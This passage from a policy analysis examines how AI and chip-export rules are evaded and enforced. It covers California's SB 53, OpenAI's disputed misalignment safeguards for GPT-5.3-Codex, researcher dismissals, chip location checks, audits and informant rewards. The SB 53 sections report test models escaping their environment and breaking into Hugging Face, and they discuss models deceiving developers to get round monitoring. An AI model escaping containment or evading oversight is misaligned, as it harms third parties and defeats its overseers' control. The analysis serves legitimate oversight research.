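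The penalty does little to offset that pressure. Suppose that proper safeguards would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $50 million in sales, a figure invented for illustration. In the deterrence condition pF ≥ b, b is $50 million and F is at most $1 million for a single violation. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would not deter the developer unless the Attorney General could prove 50 violations. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of a breach counts as a separate violation, as it does under New York's bias-audit law, so one careless launch might be one violation or many. Bad publicity may well cost the developer more than the fine.

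### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not implementing the safeguards its framework required for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

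The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself will deceive its developer or sabotage its work. OpenAI did put in place separate safeguards against human hackers who misuse the model. For a model with High cyber capability, one line of the framework calls for safeguards "against misalignment", up to OpenAI's High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment", and mentions no other condition. But the risk description beside it says that such a model could get past OpenAI's internal controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

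| Step in the argument | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the safeguards | When a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use | Only when such a model also has long-range autonomy |
| Whether the model has High cyber capability | OpenAI treated it as High | OpenAI did so as a precaution |
| Whether it has long-range autonomy | This does not affect the duty, and OpenAI cannot show that the model lacks it | It does not, judging by indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts |
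| Whether the safeguards were in place | They appear to have fallen short of the High standard | The framework did not require them |
| Conclusion | OpenAI broke its framework, and so the law | OpenAI complied with both |

OpenAI itself raised the problem in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", said it had intended the meaning in the right-hand column, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. The system card also states that OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a full safeguards report.

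Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Neither he nor the Midas Project is neutral. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode among the sources of the bill, and the year before, both groups had accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate them, as Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) described. But there is some evidence that the meaning of the text was in doubt before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same interpretation of the line as the Midas Project but qualifies it with "probably".

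The critics' reading fits the framework's wording better. The framework covers long-range autonomy in a separate table, which suggests a misalignment report for any autonomous model that reaches High in any category. If the cybersecurity line applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that table. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should make this claim in a safeguards report rather than use it as a reason to skip one.

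OpenAI's reading fits the line's purpose better. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk in the neighbouring column comes from a model that can both hack and act alone for a long time. A model that needs regular human direction is much less likely to sabotage its developer, however good it is at hacking.

Even on that reading, OpenAI has to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for this was limited. It admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to OpenAI's safety report, a US government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. That is some way short of running an attack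 without direction, but it makes the model's limits less certain.

OpenAI was also more cautious about the model's cybersecurity ability than about its autonomy. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the ability out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

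In court, the admission of ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of failing to comply with its framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, and judges must interpret the law liberally to further its purposes. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and a court might hesitate to punish a company over a sentence that careful readers had found unclear.

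If OpenAI did break the rule, "non-compliance" is a better description than "evasion", because the company disclosed the gap in its own report and explained why it had left it. It could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the line before the launch. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### The response to the allegation

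The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors commonly answer this way, so the reply doesn't show how seriously the office took the complaint. In September Not For Private Gain, which was looking for evidence that OpenAI had broken its promises, still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation.

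The Attorney General also has leverage over OpenAI through commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. A committee of the non-profit that controls the company can also stop a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay. These powers could matter more than a $1 million fine, although Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time directors, apparently without its own staff, can oversee the company closely.

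After the July incident, Johnston renewed the charge in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). The models involved had operated alone for days, so in his view OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as a reason to omit the safeguards. The incident raises a fair question about the newer models, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out five months earlier. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions and said it was conducting a thorough review.

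In February, Fortune described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but in July it called the same document voluntary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework between the two articles, which may explain the difference. If SB 53 now applies to that newer document instead, the disputed line in the Preparedness Framework may no longer have legal force. OpenAI still had not clarified the line by September, according to Not For Private Gain, which found that the company had last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

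OpenAI has changed its practice more than the text of its framework. In August it judged that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work. In September OpenAI said it had introduced full monitoring of Astra's actions and reasoning, and a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. These measures are close to the safeguards its critics had wanted in February. They show that a voluntary framework can restrain a company even when this puts the company at some disadvantage.

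### The incident outside the reporting rules

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not require that disclosure, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, which the law did not require them to report either.

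The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts.

| What the law counts | How it seems to apply to the July incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury |
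| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is the closest. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could respond that breaking through a technical barrier is not deception. A regulator could dispute that, but a reporting duty works badly if the parties must first settle a legal argument about what "deceptive" means.

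The other duties did not fill the gap. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and one of the two models was unreleased. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these cover what might go wrong, and the developer can set the schedule. Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in January 2027.

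The reporting deadline is also weak because the 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. A company that monitors its tests poorly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The federal deadline for crash reports has the same weakness.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, which OpenAI had lobbied against in 2025. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive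 had called for compulsory disclosure of such incidents.

A duty to monitor would address late discovery. But OpenAI's definition is narrow. It would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps not an earlier escape that stayed within the developer's own systems. The legislature would do better to include such escapes, even if most turn out to be minor, because reports of them would give the state a chance to act before a third party is harmed.

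Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said costly monitoring could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. The objection is weaker if the new duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Kimura thought the protections might be needed anyway.

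California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request, and Politico reported that the changes might not pass in time.

### Silence agreements and the law's protection for staff

Employees can tell a regulator things that no published report contains. In the Codex dispute, for example, they would know how widely OpenAI used the model internally and whether its own experts had doubts about the autonomy tests. Whether they speak to a regulator depends on the consequences they would face.

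Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, said his equity had made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual.

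Altman's point about enforcement is relevant, but such a clause may keep employees quiet even if the company never uses it, because they cannot know that it won't.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers. It later published a policy on raising concerns, under which any employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework.

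SB 53 now prohibits a frontier developer from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and from punishing them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection. An OpenAI employee who had thought the Codex launch was illegal could have reported it to the Attorney General without first settling what the framework meant.

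If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard is demanding, and it falls on the company, which usually controls most of the documents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

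The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers reports only to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in the same kind of role who have authority to investigate or correct the problem, which excludes reports to journalists and outside evaluators.

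In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its work across other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists in each subject may do the work just as well. But an employee who sees only the biological or cyber evidence will find it harder to judge whether the company as a whole is keeping its promises.

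The attorneys general of 15 other states wrote to Altman on 3 August, telling OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident and demanding that nobody face retaliation for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Two months later it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October and linked the dismissals to an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The two sides' accounts come mainly from Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

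OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". In a statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not describe the information or say what they had done with it.

The researchers deny mishandling information and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive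 details before sharing material. The three worry that OpenAI's statements about them have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have sent something that a policy prohibited him from sharing. OpenAI could also have applied a genuine policy more strictly to people whose views it disliked. The messages would help to settle this, and so would evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Without that evidence, the investigation OpenAI cites is hard to assess because the company conducted or commissioned it, and the researchers' explanation of OpenAI's motives is an inference.

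SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. Its ban on retaliation seems to cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, but not a report to METR. But if one of them had first raised the same danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

This gap also weakens outside evaluation. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, and such reports depend on what employees feel free to tell the evaluator. A company has good reasons to control some of that information, which may include customers' data or methods of attack. But if staff risk their jobs whenever they misjudge the limits, they will tend to say less than the rules allow. California could add evaluators appointed by the developer to the list of protected recipients, for information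 relevant to their investigation. It could also let the developer require a secure channel for the most sensitive details.

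## Designing oversight that is harder to evade

Employers in New York decide for themselves whether they need a bias audit, and server buyers state on a form where the servers will go. Regulators can rely less on such statements if they measure chips' locations, assign auditors, inspect without warning or pay insiders for information. These methods mostly help against people who break a rule. Tax authorities can also use a law that lets them consider an arrangement's purpose, even when it follows the letter of a rule.

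### Measuring where a chip is

A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply t milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance between them twice. The chip can therefore be at most d kilometres away, where

d = 200 × t ÷ 2

A server at a known place, called a landmark, can work out the farthest away a chip could be by timing its reply. A 10-millisecond round trip means that the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Congestion, detours and the chip's own processing add time, so they can make the chip seem farther away but never closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it.

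*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives two examples with a landmark in Osaka. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no radio or laser link can exceed.

| True location of the chip | One-way delay | Farthest possible distance in fibre | Farthest possible distance by any link |
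|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. If signals travel at the speed they do in fibre, the Tokyo chip's reply came too quickly for the chip to be in Shanghai, so the check clears it. The Shanghai chip's reply does not prove that it is in China, but it gives officials a reason to ask. On the stricter assumption in the last column, the check narrowly fails to clear even the Tokyo chip. IAPS tested the stricter version on real delays and found that it may fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, which is why the method needs more landmarks near China than elsewhere.

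Locating a chip by timing its replies is much harder to fool than satellite positioning, which researchers have faked with equipment costing about $200. A smuggler who slows the replies only makes it harder to confirm that the chip is where it should be. But officials who want more precise estimates than the physical limit on signal speed gives may rely on the usual delay along a route. A smuggler with a private fibre line that is faster than usual could then make a chip look closer than it is. Someone could also take over a landmark server that times the replies, or copy the key out of a chip.

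Experts disagree about how hard it is to copy the key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think an adversary with physical access could extract it. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and in small tests they identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly.

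Location checks would probably have exposed the scheme that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. A dummy server cannot reply to a landmark, and a real one in China would reply too slowly or not reply. Officials could have noticed within weeks of the servers' arrival. However, the check does not work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse. It also shows only where a chip is, not who uses it, so chips in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents would pass.

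Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The highest figure is the price of about 47 of the servers in the Thailand order. The estimates come from supporters of the idea, but the cost would be small for Nvidia even if it were several times higher. Staff may cost more, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to follow up on every chip that the checks don't clear.

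### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from the Act's passage to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

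Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location checks by signal delay are one of about four options in the committee's text. The department can choose any one of them, so the text does not necessarily require signal-delay checks. Another option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories", much like the inspections that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummies to prepare for. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the quoted wording supports the point.

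The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line.

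Nvidia's main public objection is about security, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill's text rules these features out. Critics have also compared location checks with the Clipper Chip, a US proposal of the 1990s that would have given the government a way into encrypted communications. The comparison is weak for a check that only times a reply. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that such a check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with the chip, or even exactly where the chip is.

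The objection is stronger against features that might be added later. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or switch off if nobody could verify their location. A fault in such a system, or an enemy who gained control of it, could shut down an honest customer's data centre. Foreign buyers may reasonably fear that a government that has required location verification will ask for this as well.

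The industry's argument about feasibility is weaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

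Nvidia's product is better evidence than Foster's memory. In December 2025 the company announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and it has confirmed it is developing location checks based on signal delay. Avellar and Grunewald add that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia's software is optional, though, so a smuggler would not install it.

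Nvidia has also given up its earlier argument that there is nothing to detect. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

### Auditors who do not depend on the company

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how to change this incentive comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required its more polluting plants to commission regular audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

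Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new audit system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The new system made four changes. The regulator's side assigned auditors at random. A central pool paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

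Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

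Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring auditors who were more honest. But Duflo and colleagues tested the changes largely as a package, so a government that adopts only the cheapest changes, such as random assignment, cannot expect the same result.

New York's bias audits have the same conflict of interest, because employers choose and pay the auditor. Some employers also reportedly keep the results private. The city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a covered tool, assign the auditor and receive the report directly. A second auditor could recalculate a sample of the impact ratios from the employer's records. These changes would address lenient auditing and hidden results, but not employers that say the law does not apply to them.

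Repeat measurements would be harder to use for the largest AI models. Two engineers who test a chimney a week apart can expect similar results, because its emissions change little and the units of measurement are settled. Two competent auditors of an AI model may choose different tests of whether it is dangerous and reach different answers, and the developer may have updated the model between audits. A developer can also make a model behave differently for the auditor, as the research on manipulated audits has shown. If nobody can tell which auditor was right, the regulator has no basis for paying more for accuracy.

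Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many firms able to measure their emissions. Perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable models, and the people who can test them often used to work for one of those companies or hope to. Random assignment among three evaluators would still make them less afraid of losing a client, but it would not affect their friendships at the companies or their hopes of working there.

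Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and review exporters' checks on their customers, because the bureau has too few inspectors of its own. No such accreditation exists yet. If BIS adopts the proposal, it should assign the auditors itself, because a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly arranged for a "friendly" one. It should also send its own staff to repeat some of the chip counts. Exporters would pay more for audits and lose the freedom to choose a firm that knows their business.

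### Random and unannounced checks

Suppose that one check has a chance q of catching a violation, and that each check is independent of the others. A violator escapes one check with a chance of 1 − q and escapes all n of them with a chance of (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance that one check succeeds | After 5 checks | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
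| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

A mediocre check can be effective if inspectors repeat it often enough, which helps regulators that cannot afford thorough investigations. The same is true of sampling goods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner a day or two to send them to the nearest US embassy. If a company has diverted a tenth of its chips, each request has a 10 per cent chance of selecting a missing one, and 22 requests have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

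Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add little to the work that data centres already do. They cite a study in which operators replaced 0.45 per cent of their chips each year because of faults, or nine in a fleet of 2,000. The claim holds if a company has diverted most of its chips, since four requests would then almost certainly be enough. But the 22 requests needed to detect the smaller diversion would more than triple the number of chips that the operator of such a fleet removes each year.

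The formula also overstates the benefit of repeating checks over many years, because the gain from cheating grows too. The courier company in the hypothetical city saved $60,000 a year by hiding its hiring tool, and the city inspected one employer in fifty each year. The chance of detection rises from 2 per cent in one year to 18 per cent over ten. With a single fine of $500,000, the expected penalty over ten years would be about $91,000, while the company could save up to $600,000. More checks deter such a company only if they happen within a short time or if the fine grows with the length of the violation.

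Predictable checks are less effective than the formula suggests because the violator can prepare for them. If a company knows the date, it can bring in borrowed chips or switch to a fairer model for the day. This pushes q towards zero, and ten announced checks then achieve no more than one. The word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act could permit predictable visits, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

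Inspectors can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a check catches 20 per cent of the schemes that use crude methods and none of the schemes that use good replicas, and that the two are equally common. On average it catches 10 per cent, so the formula predicts a 65 per cent chance of detection after ten checks. The true figure is

½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

It can never exceed 50 per cent, however many inspectors count the replicas. To do better, inspectors have to vary the method, for example by checking labels on one visit and switching on a sample of servers on the next. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works. They also recommend checking the credentials of the people who show inspectors around, because one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm.

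Inspectors who visit only the sites that a company or country has declared can miss secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied on such visits in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. A similar approach for AI chips would compare inspection findings with customs records, electricity use and company accounts.

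Field experiments support frequent checks. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to certainty, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Villagers knew that the auditors would come, but they could not easily thicken a finished road just before the inspection. Announced checks can therefore work where the evidence is hard to change, which is rarely the case with software.

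In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection at a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The plants, however, complied only slightly more. Officials had found more of the extreme polluters when they chose which plants to visit, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that these chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

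A regulator should probably inspect some firms at random as well as those it suspects. If it visits only the firms it already suspects, a firm that has never attracted attention can ignore it, and officials never learn what they are missing. A modest number of random visits would address both problems and leave most inspectors free to follow evidence. In New York, the city would have to examine a random sample of the employers that publish no audit, something it has so far avoided doing.

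Site visits are expensive for everyone. Live video costs less, and an auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code to show that the picture is not a recording. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video as less effective than a visit because AI can now generate convincing footage of a data centre in real time. For chips abroad, American inspectors also need the host government's cooperation, and a visit that takes weeks to arrange loses most of its surprise.

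### Rewards for informants

Even a well-hidden scheme usually has several witnesses, because people have to pack the boxes, forge the lease and enter the payments in the accounts. In the Thailand case, BIS received an anonymous tip. A reward gives witnesses a reason to accept the risk of coming forward.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a programme at BIS to reward people who report violations of US export controls, and would also protect them, according to CongressDocket's summary, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reported. The House has not voted on it, and WTFVote's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, lists it as held at the desk. The bill is not among the three export-control bills that The Business Times found in the defence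 bill.

As introduced in 2025, the bill would have paid informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects. The settlements with Applied Materials and Cadence brought in about $347 million. An informant who had prompted both cases would have received between $35 million and $104 million, enough to make up for a lost career.

The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 2010. The SEC pays the same percentages when its penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These awards show that insiders come forward with useful information, but some of them might have done so without payment, and the totals do not measure how much fraud the programme prevented.

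In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) tried to measure how much fraud the programme prevented. The programme changed less for companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds held their shares. Berger and Lee compared these companies with others for which the rewards were new, and estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the deterrence condition pF ≥ b, because a company has to assume a higher p when it knows any employee could become rich by reporting it.

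The SEC's experience also shows how much work tips can create for an agency. In the 2024 fiscal year it received nearly 25,000, more than 14,000 of them from two people. BIS is much smaller, and if it cannot sort tips quickly, it may take two years to act on a good one, as it did in the Thailand case. Companies complain that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem. The SEC partly addresses this by treating a tip as received on the date the employee reported the problem internally, if the employee then goes to the SEC within 120 days.

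Rewards are also limited by the fines that officials collect. A smuggler who stays in China pays no fine, so an informant would receive nothing. New York's fines for missing audits are usually too small to fund a reward worth risking a job for. An employee who knows that a company chose its hiring criteria to escape the law has no violation to report if the company follows those criteria. Protection from dismissal, which California now gives some AI workers, matters in all these cases because most informants will never be paid.

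### Rules that look at purpose

When a limit is precise, companies know how to stay outside it, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip. Tax authorities have faced this problem for a century, and many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule. Such a rule lets officials cancel a tax advantage if the arrangement behind it defeats the purpose of the specific provisions, even when the taxpayer followed all of them.

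Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule in its tax law since 1988. Its courts ask whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction to get it, and whether the result abuses the purpose of the law. The Supreme Court applied this test in its 2023 decision in *Deans Knight*. Canadian law stops a company from using old losses to reduce its tax after someone else acquires control of it. An investor wanted to profit from a company with about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. Instead of buying a majority of the votes, it used a contract that gave it much the same power. The court held that the company had followed the wording of the law but abused its purpose, and refused the deductions.

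A similar rule could help with foreign subsidiaries. A seller needs a licence if a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company has a reason to control a buyer by contract and let someone else own the shares. Under a purpose rule, officials could look at who directs the business and takes the profit. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a narrower version that bars the largest online platforms from splitting up their services to stay below the law's thresholds. The US rule that adds linked data centres together has the same aim.

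Such a rule would be harder to apply to the A800. The chip's slower connection did little to serve the purpose of the export limit, but BIS had chosen to publish the limit as a number. Publishing a number would achieve little if officials could punish a company for relying on it.

The main argument against broad anti-avoidance rules is that they create uncertainty. A chip takes years to design, and a manufacturer has to know at the start whether it may sell the result. Criminal penalties would be particularly unfair, because people should be able to learn from the law what is a crime. Britain tries to limit the uncertainty in its 2013 tax rule, which applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must also ask a panel of outside experts for an opinion before using the rule. The panel's opinions are not binding, but they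 make it harder for officials to act arbitrarily.

The United States has preferred to restrict only future sales. BIS can tell a company that a product will need a licence from now on, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. The European Commission can similarly classify a model as a systemic risk even if its developer stopped training just below the threshold. This approach is fairer to companies because they aren't penalised for what was lawful at the time. It also deters them less, because they keep what they earned before officials noticed, as Nvidia did with the A800.

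The government's reversal on the H20, in return for a share of the revenue, also shows how officials can misuse discretion. A company cannot plan around a national security judgement that changes so quickly, and its competitors may suspect that access to officials matters more than the chip's danger. An AI regulator with a general anti-avoidance rule would need to publish its reasons and accept court review. It could also offer binding answers to companies that ask before they launch a product.

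There is little evidence on how much these anti-avoidance rules prevent, because nobody can count the schemes that tax advisers decide not to sell. The rules probably work best alongside precise limits, as a deterrent to the few arrangements whose only plausible purpose is to get round the law. A hiring law could keep its definition of a covered tool and add that an employer may not choose its criteria mainly to escape the audit. Investigators would still have to prove the employer's motive, which is hard because few employers record it.

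### Burdens on honest firms and moves abroad

Critics of all these designs argue that honest companies will pay for the checks while dishonest ones move elsewhere. Both effects have happened under other laws.

*North-South Displacement Effects of US Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) gives a clear example of regulated activity moving abroad. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, the air near American battery-recycling plants became much cleaner. But exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, Mexican recycling plants produced more, and the health of babies born within two miles of those plants got worse. The stricter limit shifted part of the harm to people in Mexico, where it did not apply.

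AI work can move abroad more easily than a recycling plant can if the customer needs only an internet connection. But the most advanced chips still come mainly from American designers, so a data centre does not escape US export controls by moving to another country. A hiring tool or a small model is not tied to those chips. Companies are therefore more likely to avoid rules on software than rules on chips by moving, at least until Chinese manufacturers can supply good substitute chips in large numbers.

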